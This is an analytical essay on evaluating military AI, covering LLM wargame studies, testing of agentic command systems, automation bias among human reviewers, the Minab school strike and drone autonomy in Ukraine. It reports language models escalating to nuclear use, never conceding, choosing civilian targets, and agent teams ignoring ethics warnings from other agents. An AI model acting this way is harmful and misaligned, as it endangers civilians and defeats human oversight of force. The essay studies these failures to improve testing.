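Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the best comparison with humans in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. Players chose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

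The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, so not all the differences were towards violence. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often chose to let an AI-enabled weapon do the targeting. The game had no correct answers, so differing from the experts was not in itself an error.

The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their actions, and the debates the models wrote for them were unnaturally harmonious. A commander who asked such a model how three different enemy generals would react might get much the same answer for each.

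Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each announced an intention and then took an action, which did not have to match it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

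Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four matches against other models. With one, it won six of eight, and the highest level it typically escalated to rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. A planning tool might therefore seem prudent during a week of rehearsals but recommend a gamble when a brigade must finish a crossing by noon. Assessors should run the same problems with and without a deadline.

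Payne's results do not show that people would have done better, because no people played the same game. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the results. Since every game ended with a winner, the models had a reason to press on.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured legal risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose what to attack over many turns in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90.

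Drinkall also gave each strike a value for the civilian casualties it would cause. The average rose by two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that grades a model's answer to a single question would miss this increase. A staff at the river should test target-ranking software on the third day of an exercise as well as on the first morning.

These were ordinary public models without military training, and Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept. It too lacks a human comparison. Still, the gap between LLaMA and Gemini shows that switching suppliers' models can change the risk to civilians, so a staff that changes models should repeat its legal tests.

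### Testing agents that plan for themselves

Each tool in DASH did a narrow job while a person waited for the answer. An agent, by contrast, is software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which sources and tools to use. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined 240 published test practices, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

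Testers can sort a system's behaviour into classes and try a sample from each, but this can miss a dangerous decision. In an example from the paper, a system that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another and, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both are reassignments of a unit, so a tester may put them in one class and try only the first. The system passes, and the main attack later goes ahead without a screen when it is most vulnerable.

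Sorting test cases by their consequences would solve this problem. In the river crossing, the two moves would have different entries in the columns for who may suffer and whether the brigade can undo an error. The commander could also forbid the software from taking any unit off a screening or air-defence task without approval.

Another assumption, that a system gives the same output each time it is given the same problem, may not hold for planning agents. Two staffs could give an agent the same problem and receive different plans even if neither made a mistake, because each step builds on the last and small variations grow. Testers therefore have to run each problem many times and report the spread of results. An average of 97 per cent viable plans does not show whether a tool is reliable on every kind of problem or fails on the same kind every time.

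Agents that share a task can also produce conflicting plans. Richard and colleagues imagine one agent working on supply, another on strikes and a third on surveillance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans are based on different unit positions and timetables. Officers on a human staff would probably discover this while talking to one another. Experiments outside the military also suggest that a team of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that researchers from Anthropic and the MATS programme gave 12 simulated business and software tasks to single agents and to teams. In every task the teams did better on the commercial goal and worse on ethics, partly because agents with narrow jobs ignored messages from those that raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with a newer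 model, so it is not a fixed property of teams.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe for command, but may be able to support narrower ones. For example, they could show that an agent works in a stated role under stated conditions, that it followed acceptable steps to its answer, and that a separate check blocks certain actions before they happen. Test results also need an expiry date, because an agent that keeps a memory changes in use even if nobody updates its software.

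This argument rests mainly on reasoning about how agents work. The team ran no trials on military systems and could not see classified practice, which may be ahead of what armies publish. The team also left human supervision for later research. The screening example is still convincing because it depends only on how testers choose their cases.

### Intelligence work and Agent Network

Intelligence staffs maintain a running estimate, a continually updated judgement of what the enemy has and may do. Much of the work is gathering and comparing reports, then revising the estimate, and War on the Rocks argues that machines are well suited to this. It also cites an Army finding that commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data with too little analysis, so the human baseline for comparison is again lower than people might assume.

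Intelligence work is easier to test fairly than planning, because the organisers of an exercise know what was really there. They can record how sure each analyst or program was of a claim and compare that with the truth. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The scores are averaged across claims, and a lower average is better.

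In a hypothetical case, seven of ten suspected radars across a river are real. Software gives each a 90 per cent chance of being real, and an analyst gives each 60 per cent. If each estimate is scored by its squared error, where lower is better, the software scores 0.01 for each real radar and 0.81 for each decoy, an average of 0.25. The analyst scores 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.22, which is slightly better because the analyst was less sure. A commander about to fire the only rocket needs to know how far to trust the software's 90 per cent.

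Predicting what an enemy will do is harder than identifying equipment. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models' forecasts of a rival's next move were off by an average of 85 to 149 points on a scale that reached 1,000, which was often close enough to be useful. The forecasts failed when a rival broke its pattern. In one game, GPT-5.2 had tended to do less than it announced, so Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. An exercise should therefore include an enemy who behaves predictably for several days and then breaks the pattern.

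A less noticeable problem arises when an agent stores its own inferences with the observations. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the sea and passes both on to successive watches. By the third watch, a guess that a ship is hostile may look like a radar observation. The software should label every item as observed or inferred, and testers should plant a false inference to see how long it persists.

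The Pentagon launched its Agent Network in June 2026. The network's agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. If agents go straight from reports to options, planners lose the chance to ask an intelligence officer how he knows what the enemy is doing. An enemy who fools the sensors with decoys could then shape the options without tampering with the software.

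The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". This matters because software that only offers options falls outside Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews. A useful trial would give Agent Network a partly false intelligence picture and measure how often its options came with a warning. It would also compare a staff that sees only the options with one that must first approve the intelligence picture. The second staff would be slower, and the trial would show what benefit the delay brought.

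### Dividing the work of planning

The evidence most strongly supports using machines to generate options and check them against known limits. For the two bridging sites, software could calculate how long each crossing would take, which units would have to move and when they would run short of fuel. It could also match rockets to targets and update those calculations whenever a report came in. This assumes the data is sound, so the brigade needs people to maintain it and notice errors. They also need enough practice to plan without the software if the network fails.

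People still have to decide what the plan is for, how much risk to accept and what harm to civilians would be unacceptable. No DASH experiment tested a machine on those choices. The war games tested models on some of them, but the answers varied with the model and the deadline, so the results are a poor basis for delegation. People should also decide whether to believe the picture of the enemy when deception is likely.

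Ohlund's terms could blur this division. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he uses "on the loop" for a computer that makes and ranks all the recommendations, leaving a person to make some final decisions. By the usual definition, that person is in the loop. But Ohlund's usage reflects a real difference between helping to create the options and only choosing among them, and an order should specify which role the person has.

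It is still unclear how well software can write a whole plan from poor data against an enemy who adapts. DASH 3 suggests that software may become very good at this, but the experiment did not measure its performance under either condition. For now, a brigade can let the software draft plans and have its staff write one option before seeing the software's. The commander then sees at least one plan that does not share the software's assumptions, and over a year of exercises the brigade learns how often the staff's plan was better.

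## Targeting: testing whether human review works

Unlike a bad plan, a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, so armies that use software to find and rank targets cite the person who approves each strike as their main safeguard. The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said that humans will always decide what to shoot. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, quotes this alongside a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that the person approving strikes may become a "human rubber stamp". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

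An approver makes strikes safer only by rejecting wrong targets more readily than right ones. An army can measure whether its own approvers do this.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

US forces divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain.

| Step | What machines now do | What the approving person typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search drone video, satellite images and radio intercepts for possible targets | A symbol on a map with a label, sometimes with a confidence score |
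| Fix | Combine sensor readings to calculate a position | Coordinates and an image, which may be old |
| Track | Follow a moving target and pick it up again after a gap | A moving symbol, often with no sign of whether it is still the same vehicle |
| Target | Rank targets, match weapons to them, estimate damage | A shortlist, a suggested weapon and a casualty estimate |
| Engage | Steer the weapon | Live video, or nothing until impact |
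| Assess | Compare images from before and after | A report that the target is destroyed or needs another strike |

In the rocket strike at the river, all six steps happen within minutes. For a fixed site such as a headquarters, an analyst may have done the finding years before the war, and the process then relies on a database record. The approver reads the record's conclusion, "naval headquarters", perhaps without learning who reached it or when.

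Assessment, the last step, doesn't correct this. It can confirm that the missile hit the coordinates, but rubble looks much the same whether the building was a headquarters or a school.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main US targeting software. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. Staffs used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people and Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a cell that small has far fewer people who might notice something odd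 about a target.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may follow a machine's wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments have studied the first.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the suggestions right or wrong at random.

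People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those least familiar with AI had an estimated 19 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 29 per cent for those with some familiarity, then levelled off among people who knew more. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it.

Some of the advice was right, however, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake. The participants also did little better than guessing in practice, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of five aircraft when guessing would have given 2.5. They therefore had good reason to take advice, which makes these figures weak evidence about trained analysts.

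Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would reveal the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for skill and other differences. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, and no cadet was tired or under fire.

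The same paper reports that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This probably overstates their distrust. Only about half the trials offered correct advice, so the groups would have rejected it roughly nine times in ten. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

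### Wrong answers and time limits

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot gives wrong answers. They ran experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a confident explanation.

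In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who had it available got 71.0 per cent right when it was programmed to be accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was programmed to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone, even though it was set to be wrong about half the time.

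The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The paper shows that they followed wrong advice about as often as participants without the limit (72.3 per cent against 74.6 per cent), but were less likely to reject it and find the right answer. They did so for only 6.2 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, about 12 percentage points less than participants without the limit. Gupta reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure compares people who followed the wrong answer with those who rejected it and found the right one, so it mostly reflects the fall in correct overrides.

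An officer who rejects a wrong target does some good even without knowing what the building really is, because the missile is not fired. The experiment suggests that hurry may leave officers less able to work out what is wrong, and so less able to persuade a superior, though it may not make them more obedient.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Targeting officers may not learn for months, if ever, that a target was wrong.

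Reviewers also need to be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice makes people less willing to do so, even when they are paid for accuracy. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with software that is usually right.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

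Whether a reviewer helps depends on how good the machine is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

Clark (2024), in an article also called *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, describes one of the experiments, on spotting fake reviews. AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In a bird-identification task, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. MIT Sloan adds that combinations tended to work well for creating content, which resembles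 drafting a plan more than approving a target.

Asking an operator to recheck an image that the software reads better than the operator does may therefore make the results worse. The operator would help more by checking things the software has no data on, such as whether a building has changed use or whether a neighbouring unit knows something about it. The pooled experiments used older AI, and as machines overtake people at more tasks, a reviewer who only repeats the machine's work will probably become less useful.

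One remedy is to show reviewers the machine's evidence and give them time to read it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that linked an AI's claims about research papers to the passages behind them, and concludes that checking still took users more effort than they thought it was worth. An officer with 200 target records to approve would face a similar problem, with much more at stake.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

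Missile-defence crews have worked with automated target identification since the 1980s. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar system on warships. Both systems can either identify a threat and fire unless someone stops them, or leave these steps to the crew.

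The Army and Navy used this freedom differently. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training emphasised rote drills. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors worked on identifying each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Hawley, a psychologist who later led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot crews' vigilance, blames the incidents on a complex mix of human and machine failures (Hawley 2017).

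The Navy's approach had already failed in the opposite way. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

These few incidents are good evidence that training and default settings affect what a human in the loop does, but they can't show which service made fewer mistakes, especially since the two faced different threats. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report that favours certifying weapons before the Pentagon signs contracts, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot case suggests that this is only partly true, because an army can change a default mode or a training course without buying a new missile.

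### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has used two decision-support systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender helps identify suspected militants. The army has confirmed that both exist. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denies using AI to identify terrorists, and says analysts must examine each target independently.

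The most serious allegations come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it despite knowing that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. If both numbers were right, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Officers also said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man.

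Outsiders can't verify these figures. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists a false-positive rate of 10 to 20 per cent as a documented finding, but the rate should be treated as an allegation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

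The two explanations have different remedies. If officers had only seconds to review each target, adding officers or reviewing fewer targets would help. But if commanders had lowered the standard of proof, a reviewer could apply that standard perfectly and still approve many wrong targets.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

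The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls. These images are among the firmest evidence in the case because anyone can check them.

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose account the Los Angeles Times published. They said the missiles were American Tomahawks, and that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. As a result, they said, the site was entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

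The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Stein describes the same mistake in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a 2026 talk on nuclear regulation. A reviewer who receives no warning concludes that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem. The aircraft experiments did not measure this kind of error.

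Specialists in civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved the team. The officials said it was unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the school.

Nobody has publicly established that Maven chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses this, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The Post also reported that Maven ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

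The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation, and a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software failed. Since the strike, it has added tools to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target. If the officials' account is correct, staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform, even if Palantir is right about its contract. An army should ask its reviewers what they think the software checks and compare their answers with what it does.

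In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The officials said at the time that the Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In late October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

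### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing the whole list takes 500 hours of work, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift without a break. Two separate reviews of each target would take about 84 people.

Thirty minutes is an assumption, meant to allow time to find a recent image, compare it with the record and search other databases for notes like the analyst's from 2019. Reviewing a radar in the desert may take less time, and reviewing a building in a crowded city may take much more.

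With fewer reviewers, each target gets less attention. If ten people, the size of Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts, split all thousand targets in one shift, they would have 7.2 minutes for each, and one person working alone would have 43 seconds.

However, an army can review the first day's targets in advance. Ten people working 12-hour days could spend half an hour on each of a thousand fixed sites in just over four days. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a weak excuse for skipping checks before an opening attack that the attacker has time to plan. The shortage limits review more when targets appear during the fighting, and half-hour reviews are impossible for air-defence decisions that crews must make in seconds.

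The number of wrong targets that get through review is the number of targets, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss. For a list of 1,000 targets, it works out as follows.

| Wrong targets on the list | Left if reviewers catch 20% | Left if they catch 42% | Left if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 29 | 5 |
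| 100 (10%) | 80 | 58 | 10 |

The first two detection rates come from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the first without pay and feedback and the second with both. The participants were solving puzzles, so the rates only illustrate how much the result depends on the reviewers. Even in the best case shown, where 1 per cent of targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those, one wrong target, possibly a school, remains.

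Reviewers also reject correct targets. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its correct ones. At those rates, reviewers checking a list of 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, would remove about 10 wrong targets and 69 correct ones. Of the 921 left, 40 would be wrong. Five hundred hours of work would have cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 4.3. A commander who learned that seven out of eight rejected targets were correct might well press the reviewers to approve more.

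Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. If each reviewer catches 20 per cent of errors independently, two reviewers reduce the 50 wrong targets to 32, compared with 40 for one reviewer. But if both read the same out-of-date record, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. At Minab, an extra approver with access only to the main database would probably have added little protection.

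### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To learn how many errors a team of reviewers catches, an army has to give the team some targets it knows are wrong and count how many the team rejects. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and the screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted them. But an army should plant errors only in an exercise, on a copy of the target list that is not connected to any weapon.

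The planted errors should resemble those that have killed people or plausibly could. They might include a barracks that has become a clinic, a friendly vehicle labelled hostile, coordinates that point to the building next door, and a convincing decoy. In some cases the software should recommend the wrong target with high confidence. In others it should fail to warn of a problem, as staff at Centcom reportedly expected it to do. Each error needs a clue that a diligent reviewer could reach, or the test will measure luck. The army should also record whether the clue was on the main screen or in another database, because a team that misses only clues in other databases needs better access more than better training.

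People outside both the unit and the software company should choose the test errors and keep the answers secret. They should keep errors rare, since reviewers who expect an error in one of every ten targets will look harder than they would in war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

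When errors are rare, the test takes many reviewer-hours. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, planting 60 errors requires 3,000 targets and, at half an hour each, 1,500 reviewer-hours. If the team catches 48 of the 60, its score is 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 88 per cent. Smaller tests can be very misleading, since a team that catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss about one in seven over the long run. An army could save time by using short sessions with frequent errors to find out which kinds reviewers miss, then running one long exercise with rare errors to test their vigilance.

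The exercise should vary the conditions the army can control. Some reviewers should have two minutes per target, some ten and some thirty. Some should see the software's recommendation at once, while others first record their own view from the raw evidence. The revised US targeting doctrine expects people to monitor actions that AI initiates, so some reviewers should work under a rule that the strike goes ahead unless they stop it. A group working without the software would show whether the software helps reviewers.

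Scorers should separately count right targets approved, right targets rejected, wrong targets approved, wrong targets rejected, and cases the reviewer sent back as unverifiable. Sending a target back should count as a success if the evidence was inadequate. Otherwise, reviewers will learn to guess. They should get their results soon after each session, while they still remember what they looked at.

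The commander should set the pass mark beforehand, based on how many wrong strikes would be tolerable. Suppose tests show that 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and the commander will accept no more than one wrong strike per thousand targets proposed. The reviewers must then catch 90 per cent of the errors. If each reviewer needs half an hour per target to do that, ten reviewers can check 240 targets in a 12-hour shift. A commander who wants to strike a thousand that day must find 32 more reviewers, start the reviews earlier, or state in the order that some targets will go ahead without a proper review.

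## Air defence, drones and robots: time, radio links and numbers

A targeting staff short of reviewers can start its reviews earlier, but an air-defence crew can't review a missile that the enemy has not yet fired. In protection and manoeuvre, a person may have too little time to decide, no radio link to the machine, or too many machines to attend to. Each problem has its own remedies, so an army should know which one it faces before it concludes that a person can't decide.

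### Eleven seconds for ten missiles

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in 29 seconds. The crew needs 8 seconds to track it and the interceptor needs 10 to reach it, which leaves 11 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has about one second per decision.

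The same calculation gives very different results for other threats. The table uses the same 18 seconds for tracking and interception for every threat, although in practice both times would vary.

| Threat | Detected at | Speed | Time to arrival | Time to decide | Share for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 20 km | 680 m/s | 29 s | 11 s | 1 s |
| Fast missile, detected earlier | 40 km | 680 m/s | 59 s | 41 s | 4 s |
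| Propeller-driven attack drone | 20 km | 50 m/s | 400 s | 382 s | 38 s |
| Small quadcopter | 2 km | 30 m/s | 67 s | 49 s | 5 s |

An officer has time to look at each drone in an attack by ten propeller-driven drones, but has less than four seconds for each if a hundred attack. Large numbers of cheap drones can therefore leave too little time for a human to approve each engagement, as fast missiles can.

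Earlier detection gives the officer more time. Ukraine's Zvook system detects drones by sound, using stations that cost about $500 each. A station can detect a drone 4.8 km away and reports it within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 96 seconds to cover that distance, which leaves the crew 84 seconds after the report. Stations placed farther forward would give them more time. A ship gets less warning of a fast, low-flying missile, because the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close.

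For this reason, navies gave their last line of defence to machines decades ago. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, has been in service since 1980 and can search, track and fire by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it. If the sailor had to approve every shot, some missiles would get through while he or she was deciding about others. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun finds and tracks attack drones and works out where to aim, and Visser reports that it has also shot down some cruise missiles. Where crews have more time, armies can still require human approval. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the US Army tested an anti-drone turret at Fort Bragg in 2026 that needed a person's authorisation to fire.

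Eleven seconds is still enough for one decision about the whole raid. An officer can order the system to engage everything on a given bearing, or to hold fire because the apparent missiles are returning aircraft. The officer can do this only if the display shows the raid as a group and someone has already decided what would justify holding fire.

A crew can also make most of the decision beforehand. At the river, the brigade's air-defence officer might allow a gun to fire automatically from 5 a.m. to 9 a.m. at objects within 2 km of the bridge that are flying towards it below 300 metres. The officer would exclude the corridor friendly drones use to return. A person would still decide what the gun may shoot at, but at 4.30 a.m., with half an hour to consult maps and flight plans.

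The weakness of this arrangement is that the decision depends on what the officer knew at 4.30. If a medical helicopter has to land beside the bridge at 7, somebody must change the limits before it arrives. Still, well-chosen limits may protect friendly aircraft better than last-second approval, which failed in some of the Patriot incidents.

### Jamming and the last kilometre

A radio-controlled drone often loses its pilot's signal just before it reaches the target. Jammers cover that signal with noise, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km behind the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres ahead, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

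Terminal guidance lets a drone steer itself to its target if the radio link fails near the end of the flight. The pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works, and software on board then tracks it in the camera image. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that this raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones now often do what used to take eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, mostly about 2024, and manufacturers have a reason to quote high ones. But a module costs only $50 to $100, so it would be worth buying even for a much smaller improvement.

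The pilot still picks the target, but may have to make the final choice earlier as the software improves. According to The Decoder, target recognition once worked at 300 metres but now averages 1 km in combat and can reach 2 km in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 km in 72. In 72 seconds a soldier can surrender or an ambulance can pull up beside a tank, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone back.

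A drone can also avoid jamming by unreeling a fibre-optic cable behind it as it flies, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Both armies in Ukraine use such drones, although the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Some drones now go beyond terminal guidance and search for targets themselves. Experts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets on their own once crews have launched them towards an area (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown, a weapons analyst at Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds of them to a rough target area more than 100 miles away, where AI would direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them.

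This seems to make out of date the CSIS finding that no weapon in Ukraine could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. It is unclear whether an operator approves each Hornet's target by video. If nobody does, using the Hornet is similar to the six-hour hunt for rocket launchers that lawyers disagree about.

Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, an attack drone with an onboard computer that can search for and select targets. This description comes from Russia's enemy and does not show how often Russian crews let the computer choose. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) reported growing use of AI-guided drones in the war and explained why jamming may become less effective against them.

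There appears to be no reliable public figure for the share of missions that are autonomous. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones accounted for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that includes drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features and produced about two million drones in all, which would put the AI share at around half a per cent. That figure is old and counts purchases rather than missions, and many of the AI drones had only terminal guidance. An army that wants a useful figure should count separately the missions in which software navigated, those in which it steered the final dive and those in which it chose the target.

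Specialists in Ukraine still see a need for operators. One interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects an operator to guide the drone to the target area, where it can search by itself if the link fails. The specialist warned that a drone sent 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

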